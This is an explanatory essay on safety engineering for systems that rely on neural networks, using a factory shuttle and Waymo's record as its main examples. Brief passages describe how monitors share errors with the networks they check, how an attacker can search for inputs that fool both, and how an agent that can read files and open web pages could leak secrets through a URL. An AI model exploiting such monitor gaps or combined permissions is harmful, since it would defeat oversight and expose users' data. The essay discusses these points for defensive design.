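An operational design domain is the stated conditions under which a system is allowed to operate, such as certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. If failures are concentrated in a few conditions, excluding those conditions removes much of the risk. It also leaves engineers with fewer situations to test.

The restriction fails if conditions change during a journey or if nobody thought to list a dangerous condition. San Francisco's power cut affected streets where Waymo's cars normally drove. The system therefore needs to detect when it has left its domain and then stop safely.

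The shuttle's operator suspends the service in heavy snow. Snow can start between weather checks, so we assume that one in ten of the 50 snow failures still happens. That leaves five, and the total falls from 101 to 56.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A system can also refuse to rely on a network when the input is unfamiliar. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) points out that most classifiers have no "don't know" output. Designers therefore have to add one. They can reject a picture if the network's confidence is below a set minimum, or if the picture's internal representation in the network is too far from those of all the training pictures.

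If the shuttle checks ten pictures a second and wrongly rejects one familiar picture in 10,000, it stops needlessly about every 17 minutes. Loosening the threshold makes these stops rarer but lets more unfamiliar pictures through. Some failures also happen on pictures that look ordinary. When Gottschalk and colleagues grouped test pictures by how confident two networks were, the networks' errors had a correlation close to 1 in the most confident group. Some of these pictures may have been mislabeled, but where the networks were actually wrong, neither a confidence check nor the second network would have caught the error.

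Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a network's confidence into a statistical guarantee. The network produces a list of possible labels for each input, and the list contains the right label with a chosen probability, for example 99 percent. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Collect 999 labelled pictures that the network didn't train on.
2. Give each picture a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the right label, so a high score means a bad prediction.
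3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 990th as the threshold.
4. For a new picture, list every label whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the new picture comes from the same distribution as the others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 990 at least 99 percent of the time. The argument works for any network, although a bad one will produce long lists.

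The guarantee is an average over all pictures, so it may not be enough for the shuttle. If only 1 percent of pictures contain an obstacle, a method that always answers "clear" is right 99 percent of the time but misses every obstacle. Engineers can fix this by setting the threshold with obstacle pictures only. Then the list leaves out "obstacle" for at most 1 percent of the pictures that contain one. To lower this to one in 1,000, they need at least 999 obstacle pictures.

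Conformal prediction's guarantee does not hold under distribution shift. If engineers set a threshold on summer pictures, the guarantee doesn't extend to winter ones, because a winter picture's score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the summer scores. Conformal prediction is useful for measuring uncertainty within the operational design domain, but engineers need a separate check that the system is still inside that domain.

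For the shuttle, a check for unfamiliar pictures catches four of the five remaining snow failures, which reduces the total from 56 to 52. It doesn't catch failures involving people hidden behind lorries, because a parked lorry is a familiar sight. The gain is small because the snow rule had already prevented most of the failures this check can catch.

### A simple backup

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system most of the time, and a simple, verified one takes over if a monitor detects that the system is about to cross a limit. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and verified software lets it rearrange the items but not change them. The verified software then checks that the result is in order, which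 is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

When a controller moves a machine, the monitor can check whether the backup could still recover after a command, even though it often can't tell whether the command is the best one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controller should keep the aircraft within limits that a simpler controller can handle. The simpler controller uses methods from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years.

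*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the wider family of such methods, called runtime assurance. For example, in May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The main controller was the pilot, but the same system would work with a neural network, because it doesn't depend on how the main controller makes its decisions.

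The monitor must act before danger becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues mention a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't avoid it. If a vehicle can slow down at a rate of a and the distance to the nearest possible obstacle is d, then its speed must be at most

√(2ad),

leaving aside the delay before the brakes act. With a at 3 metres per second squared and d at 6 metres, the limit is 6 metres per second, or about 22 km/h.

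The guarantee depends on the monitor's information. An aircraft can compare its position with a terrain map, but no map shows where every pedestrian is. If the monitor relies on the same network to locate obstacles, it won't brake for a person the network has missed. Runtime assurance therefore protects better against bad decisions than against bad perception. It also fails if the machine behaves differently from the engineers' model, or if a fault in the complex controller can damage or delay the backup. Hobbs and colleagues note that it adds cost and parts that can fail, so designers shouldn't use it where a simple controller is enough.

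The backup can be much less capable than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental, because it lets engineers verify a controller that only has to keep the system safe. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) relaxes the requirements further by replacing advance verification of the backup with checks during operation.

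The shuttle gets a simple speed limiter with a map of the places where lorries park. The limiter slows the shuttle near those places so that it can stop for someone who steps out. If this prevents 25 of the 30 failures involving hidden people, the total falls from 52 to 27. The other five happen next to lorries parked in places that aren't on the map.

### Narrow permissions and reversible actions

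Engineers can also limit the harm a wrong decision can cause. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets a patient take a potentially lethal painkiller by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient's judgement, so the system must be safe whatever the patient does. Such pumps normally limit the dose and ignore further presses for a set time.

The same approach suits AI agents. A company can let an agent draft emails but not send them, or pay only approved suppliers, up to a daily limit. It can back up every file the agent changes, and delay payments for a day so that someone can cancel them. CaMeL enforces rules of this kind on an agent's actions. A daily limit of £500 caps the loss however often the model fails, even if an attacker controls every input, so the company doesn't need to know the failure rate.

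However, permissions that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that is allowed to read private files and open web pages can leak a secret by putting it in a web address. Many actions are also harder to reverse than they appear. For example, people who have read a leaked document still know what it said after it is deleted. The shuttle gains little from this approach because nobody can undo a collision.

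### Human takeover

Many designs rely on a person to take over when the network fails. People can often understand a situation that no designer foresaw, but they are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved like a clock hand and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Improving the network can make this problem worse because its supervisor then has less to do.

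Drivers also need time to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a request. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. These were calm situations in which the car prompted the driver to take over. When a network misses an obstacle and the system doesn't detect the error, the driver gets no prompt and has to spot both the obstacle and the car's failure to react.

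A safety driver can fail to step in, as the fatal crash in Tempe shows. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the driver had been looking at her phone and did not brake in time. Remote supervisors face a further problem, because a single cause can leave many vehicles needing help at once, as seems to have happened to Waymo in San Francisco.

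Human takeover is more reliable if the system can wait safely for an answer. A radiologist can look again at a scan the network has set aside, and a parked car can wait for instructions. An attendant on board the shuttle has only a second or two to react. If the attendant prevents one in five of the remaining failures, the total falls from 27 to about 22.

### What determines the shuttle's failure rate

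| Safeguard added | Failures to stop per million obstacles | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None (camera and one network) | 1,000 | The test obstacles resemble the real ones |
| Radar channel | 101 | One in ten failures has a common cause |
| No service in heavy snow | 56 | The service stops in time in nine cases out of ten |
| Check for unfamiliar pictures | 52 | Most of the remaining snow pictures look unfamiliar |
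| Speed limiter | 27 | The map shows most places where lorries park |
| Attendant | 22 | The attendant reacts in time once in five |

Together the safeguards make failures about 45 times rarer. The estimate depends most on the share of failures with a common cause. If this share were 20 percent instead of 10, with the same mix of causes, the final figure would be about 42 instead of 22. If the radar's other failures were ten times rarer, the figure would fall by less than one.

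An engineer who assumed the two channels were independent would have started from one failure in a million instead of 101, and ended with an estimate more than twenty times too low. About 16 of the 22 failures come from the shared clock and bracket, so separate clocks and brackets would help more than another network. By the rule of three, testing the final figure directly would take about 140,000 obstacles without a failure. That is a lot for one factory, but far fewer than the three million needed to support a claim of one in a million.

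### Monitors made of neural networks

A common objection, supported by good evidence, is that many monitors are themselves neural networks and so inherit the brittleness they are supposed to guard against. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested probes, which are simple classifiers that judge from a language model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Comparing probes from two models exposed only between a third and two fifths of the more accurate probe's mistakes. Both probes were wrong about the rest, so the comparison missed them. Choosing models from different families hardly reduced the shared errors.

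But a monitor that catches a third of the mistakes is still useful, as long as engineers don't rely on it to catch more. Some errors also matter less in a monitor than in the main network. If a false alarm only makes the shuttle slow down briefly, engineers can set the monitor to react to the slightest sign of an obstacle. And some monitors have an easier task than the network they check, just as checking that a list is in order is easier than sorting it. Monitors that enforce simple rules on speed, distance or payments don't need a neural network.

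The objection is strongest for perception. No simple rule can establish that a picture contains no pedestrian, so checking the answer is about as hard as producing it. A different sensor can help, but software still has to interpret its data. An attacker who can test inputs against both the network and its monitor can also look for one that fools both. Engineers therefore shouldn't multiply the failure rates of the network and the monitor unless they have evidence about how often both fail at once.

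### Tasks with no safe fallback

Detecting a failure helps only if there is something safe to do next. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on its wings, and disconnected the system if the programs' outputs differed too much. The crew could then land safely using backup procedures.

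The safe fallback differs between systems, and some systems have none. Hobbs and colleagues note that a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit and an aeroplane can circle, but only until its fuel runs low. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause an accident. A surgical robot can't always stop in the middle of a cut, and a ventilator can't stop at all. The missile interceptor in Knight and Leveson's experiment had no safe default either, because failing to launch at a real missile and launching at a false target could both be disastrous.

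These tasks need a backup that can finish the job, like the simpler flight controller on the Boeing 777. Engineers can build one if they know a simple method that works well enough. But people often choose neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program any other way. If such a task also has no safe fallback, the system can't be much more reliable than the networks or people available to do it.

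## Standards, safety cases and the decision to deploy

A government regulator decides whether an aircraft may go into service, while for many other products the company itself decides. The system will sometimes fail, so neither can demand proof that it won't. They have to decide based on an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### A safety case for the shuttle

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support, and states the doubts that remain. For the factory shuttle, which failed to stop for about 22 obstacles in a million even with all its safeguards, the main claim might be that the chance of it killing any given worker is below 1 in 10,000 a year. The figures below are again illustrative.

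| Supporting claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle fails to stop for at most 25 people in a million | Tests of each sensor and an analysis of shared causes | Nobody has tested the complete shuttle often enough to confirm the figure |
| It has to stop for at most 5,000 people a year | A month of counting on the site | The count took place in summer |
| At most 2 percent of collisions are fatal | A top speed of 20 km/h and injury statistics for cars | The shuttle is not shaped like a car |
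| The 100 workers share the risk about equally | Shift plans | Some people work near the parked lorries all day |

Multiplying these figures implies that the shuttle would hit someone about once every eight years and kill someone about once every 400 years. Each worker's risk of death would then be 1 in 40,000 a year, which leaves a fourfold margin for errors in the estimates.

An assessor might then ask about the people near the lorries. If one loader bears half the total risk, that person's chance of death is 1 in 800 a year and the main claim is false, although the network is no worse. The operator could fix this with a barrier beside the loading area.

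The learned component makes the first row harder to support, because engineers have no complete specification to check it against and must rely mostly on test results. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the probability of failure per use in IEC 61508 corresponds to a network's error rate when each input is weighted by how often it occurs in use. Engineers must therefore also argue in the safety case that the test pictures match what the shuttle will encounter on the site.

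A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe. The usual protection against this is an independent assessor who looks for flaws in the argument.

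### What the rules require

ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, which cover road vehicles, are the most relevant documents. Article 15 of the EU AI Act and the machine-learning guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, are also relevant.

| Document | Main requirement | Who sets the acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | A search for hazards that arise without any fault | The developer |
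| UL 4600 (2020) | A safety case and an independent assessment of it | The developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety requirements for an AI component's data, training and use | The developer, from the vehicle's safety goals |
| EASA guidance (2024) | Evidence about data, training and the limits of use | Existing aviation rules, for the whole system |
| AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The Act gives no number |

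Older standards such as ISO 26262 deal with broken parts and software bugs, but a network that misses a pedestrian may be working exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure. Under it, developers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the risk in the known hazardous situations, search for unknown ones, and set their own criterion for when the remaining risk is low enough.

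Phil Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics that a safety case must cover and requires measurements after release that would reveal if a claim were false, but it sets no pass mark. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, so developers must derive requirements for the training data from the vehicle's hazards.

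EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more independent ones. Developers are expected to provide a numerical bound on how well a network will perform on new data. For large networks, such bounds are often too loose to be useful, so much depends on testing and on the design of the system around the network. The aircraft as a whole must still meet aviation's usual numerical limits.

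Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and mentions backups as one way to achieve this. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article also covers systems that keep learning from data their own outputs have influenced. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this feedback can cause distribution shift.

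These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The duties will not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because under the EU AI Act's *Article 2* only a few other articles cover them. But future EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account.

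Only the aviation rules fix a failure rate in advance, and it applies to the aircraft's functions rather than to the network. The other documents mainly prescribe a process. That is understandable, since nobody could test a network against a very low limit, but it lets two companies follow the same standard and end up with very different failure rates. Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that standards offered only high-level principles and left the methods open to interpretation. ISO/PAS 8800 has since added detail, but it can't supply the missing measurements.

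### The National Academies' findings

The National Academies' 2025 study of machine learning in safety-critical systems has five main findings:

- Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and they must reconcile them.
- Machine learning matches or exceeds people at many tasks, but in physical systems it brings risks such as classification errors and attacks.
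- Today's components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use, because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events.
- Safe use requires a new engineering discipline and new research.
- Existing guidance is not enough, and both general and industry-specific standards and tests have to improve.

In the study, the committee asks for components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain, but also states that they "will never be perfect". These positions are compatible if the verified level is below 100 percent and the rest of the system compensates for the components' errors. The committee also wants systems to detect new situations while in use, so that developers can collect data on them and retrain the network. It concedes that such detection works only if the training data vary in all the important ways, which nobody can check before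 release.

This is a strong reason to keep watching a system after approval, but the National Academies committee doesn't want accidents to be the main source of evidence. It notes that America's aviation regulator usually gets involved early in development, while its road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), usually does so near the end. The committee recommends that manufacturers show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used. It also suggests review boards like those that approve experiments on people.

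### How many miles would be enough?

Driverless cars have the longest public record of any safety-critical system that depends on neural networks. In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, asked how much driving it would take to show that such cars are as safe as human drivers. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

If a fleet has the same death rate as human drivers, its chance of covering n miles without a death is about

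(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ.

If autonomous cars had the same death rate as human drivers, they would have a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives this mileage, which follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, instead of only showing that it is below the human rate, would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

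Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough. Test driving can therefore answer the question for injuries long before it can for deaths. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that RAND's researchers had not mentioned Butler and Finelli or Littlewood and Strigini. Both pairs had made the same kind of calculation for aircraft more than twenty years earlier.

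### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The table gives the number of its cars involved in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, and Waymo's estimate of the same rate for human drivers in those areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
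| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The top row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because 3 is such a small count, the true average could be as high as about 9, but even that would be about 85 percent below the human figure. The result has also held up as mileage has grown. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reported a 92 percent reduction, and Quartz (2026) reported 94 percent at 220 million miles.

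The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes at intersections, against an expected 404 for human drivers. They were in 88 front-to-rear crashes, against an expected 169. These include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, which better perception can only partly prevent.

### Choosing the human drivers

The result depends on which human drivers Waymo compares its cars with. The company uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because the human rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The company cannot adjust for the time of day with these data.

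Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so the adjustment can't explain those results.

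The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and many old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of drivers overall and of drivers of newer cars. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of newer cars, so old cars explain little of the difference. The study did not separate out sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

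Waymo does the main analysis itself, although it has published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. Hawkins mentions safety advocates who consider the data incomplete. Analysts cited by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also leaves out crashes that a Waymo car may have helped cause without touching anything, because police statistics don't count vehicles that weren't part of the collision.

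A system with a low average crash rate can also behave unacceptably. In his work on how safe is safe enough, to which he refers readers in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Koopman argues that a good average doesn't excuse careless driving or a shift of risk from passengers to pedestrians. Waymo's figures show no sign of such a shift, since injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93 percent less frequent than for human drivers. The figures are less informative about careless driving that doesn't hurt anyone.

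### The same mistake twice

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software had misjudged the pickup's path because the pickup was facing the wrong way for its direction of travel. Nobody was hurt. Waymo updated all its cars within about a month and filed a recall covering 444 of them.

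Both cars made the mistake because they ran the same software. This also made the remedy faster, since one correction fixed the whole fleet.

Corrections don't always work the first time. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some after the company had changed its software. Waymo filed another recall in December. Each incident could have killed a child, but nobody was injured, so none of them appear in the injury rates.

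### What the mileage leaves open

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a system with brittle components can injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets. The cars' networks still make errors, but several types of sensors, a restricted operating area and cautious driving evidently keep most of those errors from hurting anyone.

The record shows much less about deaths. The mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths. Waymo's cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025, in which another vehicle ran into the Waymo car. Even if those were the only two, the true rate could be anywhere from a tenth of the human average to more than twice that average. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

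Simulation helps a little. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each crash with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But people caused these crashes, so the simulation can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a network would cause.

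Rare catastrophes are even harder to rule out. Suppose a hidden fault causes, on average, one accident per billion miles, and each accident kills 50 people. That fault alone would make the cars more than four times as deadly per mile as human drivers. Yet there is about a 76 percent chance that it would not have caused an accident in 271 million miles. Like any test on ordinary inputs, the miles also provide little evidence about how the cars would handle a deliberate attack.

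### Three tests of acceptable risk

The simplest test is whether the system is safer than the people it replaces. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. The test is harder to apply when the human drivers have had few accidents. If the shuttle's human drivers hit one person in six years, their true rate could be anything from one collision in 240 years to nearly one a year.

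British law uses a different test. Employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE, the British regulator, treats a worker's annual risk of death as generally intolerable above 1 in 1,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* looks for similar tests of when developers have reduced a risk enough, with stricter controls for greater risks.

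A fixed ceiling limits catastrophic harm regardless of the benefits. Aviation, for example, has a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. An airline can't justify exceeding it by showing that its flights are useful or that a safer aircraft would cost too much.

A small shuttle travelling at 20 km/h can't kill more than a few people at once, so it stays below any reasonable ceiling on catastrophic harm, however badly its network performs. The comparison with human drivers is inconclusive, so the decision depends mainly on the British test. Giving each sensor its own clock and bracket would remove about 70 percent of the failures and prevent about 0.018 deaths over ten years. British government departments value preventing a death at about £2 million, so the change is worth about £35,000, plus the value of preventing injuries. If the parts cost £10,000, the operator has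 to fit them.

The National Academies warn that attackers could target a neural network that can open and close every switch in a national electricity grid, and cut off power to hospitals and other essential services. Comparing such a network with human operators is almost useless because national blackouts are so rare. The cost test fails too, because the estimates of expected loss vary so widely that they could justify almost any safety budget. If a blackout would cost £10 billion and experts put its yearly probability anywhere between one in a thousand and one in a million, the expected loss is between £10,000 and £10 million a year.

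A ceiling on acceptable risk makes the decision clearer for the grid. If society accepts a national blackout caused by the network at most once in a million years, no feasible test can show that the network stays under that ceiling, so the operator has to limit the harm in some other way. For example, simple hardware could stop the network from disconnecting more than 1 percent of customers in an hour. If nobody can build such a safeguard, the network fails to meet this standard.

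### Release in stages, and withdrawal

An approved system can enter service gradually, so that common faults appear while few people are exposed to them. Waymo starts in a new city with a specialist in the car, then removes the specialist and carries only employees, and later admits the public. In Houston it carried more than 100,000 people from a waiting list over six months before opening the service to everyone in August 2026.

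Each stage can reveal only faults common enough to appear in it. A million miles of driving will almost certainly expose a fault that occurs once in 100,000 miles, but has a 99 percent chance of missing one that occurs once in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a million miles without an injury would only show that the injury rate is below 3 per million miles, which is slightly better than the human average. So monitoring has to continue after the last stage.

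Good monitoring counts accidents and also checks the assumptions in the safety case. The shuttle's operator should record how often people step out in front of it and whether the service stops in time when it snows. If the shuttle has to stop for 10,000 people a year instead of the assumed 5,000, the safety case needs revising before anyone gets hurt.

Outsiders also need reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of self-driving vehicles, and Waymo's analysis depends on those reports. But the rules can change. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), an amendment in June 2025 removed the postcode of a crash from the reporting form, and NHTSA restored it in September.

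Software updates make monitoring harder because Waymo's figures combine every version that has driven without a human driver. A new version could be worse without noticeably changing the average. Waymo tests each version before release, and the National Academies expect that rules on retesting after changes will expand to cover retrained networks.

Somebody must also have the power to stop the service. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, which was meant to be the safe response. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information, and Cruise recalled 950 cars. The cars could be withdrawn because the city had other transport. Withdrawing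 a neural network would be much harder if a hospital or a power grid could no longer operate without it.

### Should some uses be off limits?

Carchidi expects the benefits of machine learning to remain sharply limited because it is difficult to use in safety-critical systems. If its unreliability is permanent, one can argue against using neural networks in such systems at all. Companies under commercial pressure may overstate how well their safeguards work, and a simple ban is easier to enforce than a complicated safety case. A ban also protects against faults nobody has imagined, which a list of stated doubts cannot include.

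The case against a general ban is that the alternatives fail too. Human drivers killed more than 30,000 people in the United States in 2013. If Waymo's estimates are right, a ban would have led to about 840 more crashes with injuries over the same mileage. A network can also be useful without being in control. In the electricity grid, for example, it could forecast demand and suggest actions while people and simple hardware operate the switches.

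Permanent brittleness alone is a weak reason for a ban, because it applies equally to a network that drives a slow shuttle and one that controls a national grid. The case for a ban is much stronger when one failure could do enormous harm, nothing independent of the network limits that harm, and nobody can test for such a failure in advance. A person who only approves the network's decisions may not count as an independent limit, since people are poor at supervising machines that rarely fail. A ban can be lifted if engineers later find a way to limit the harm, even if the network is as brittle as before.
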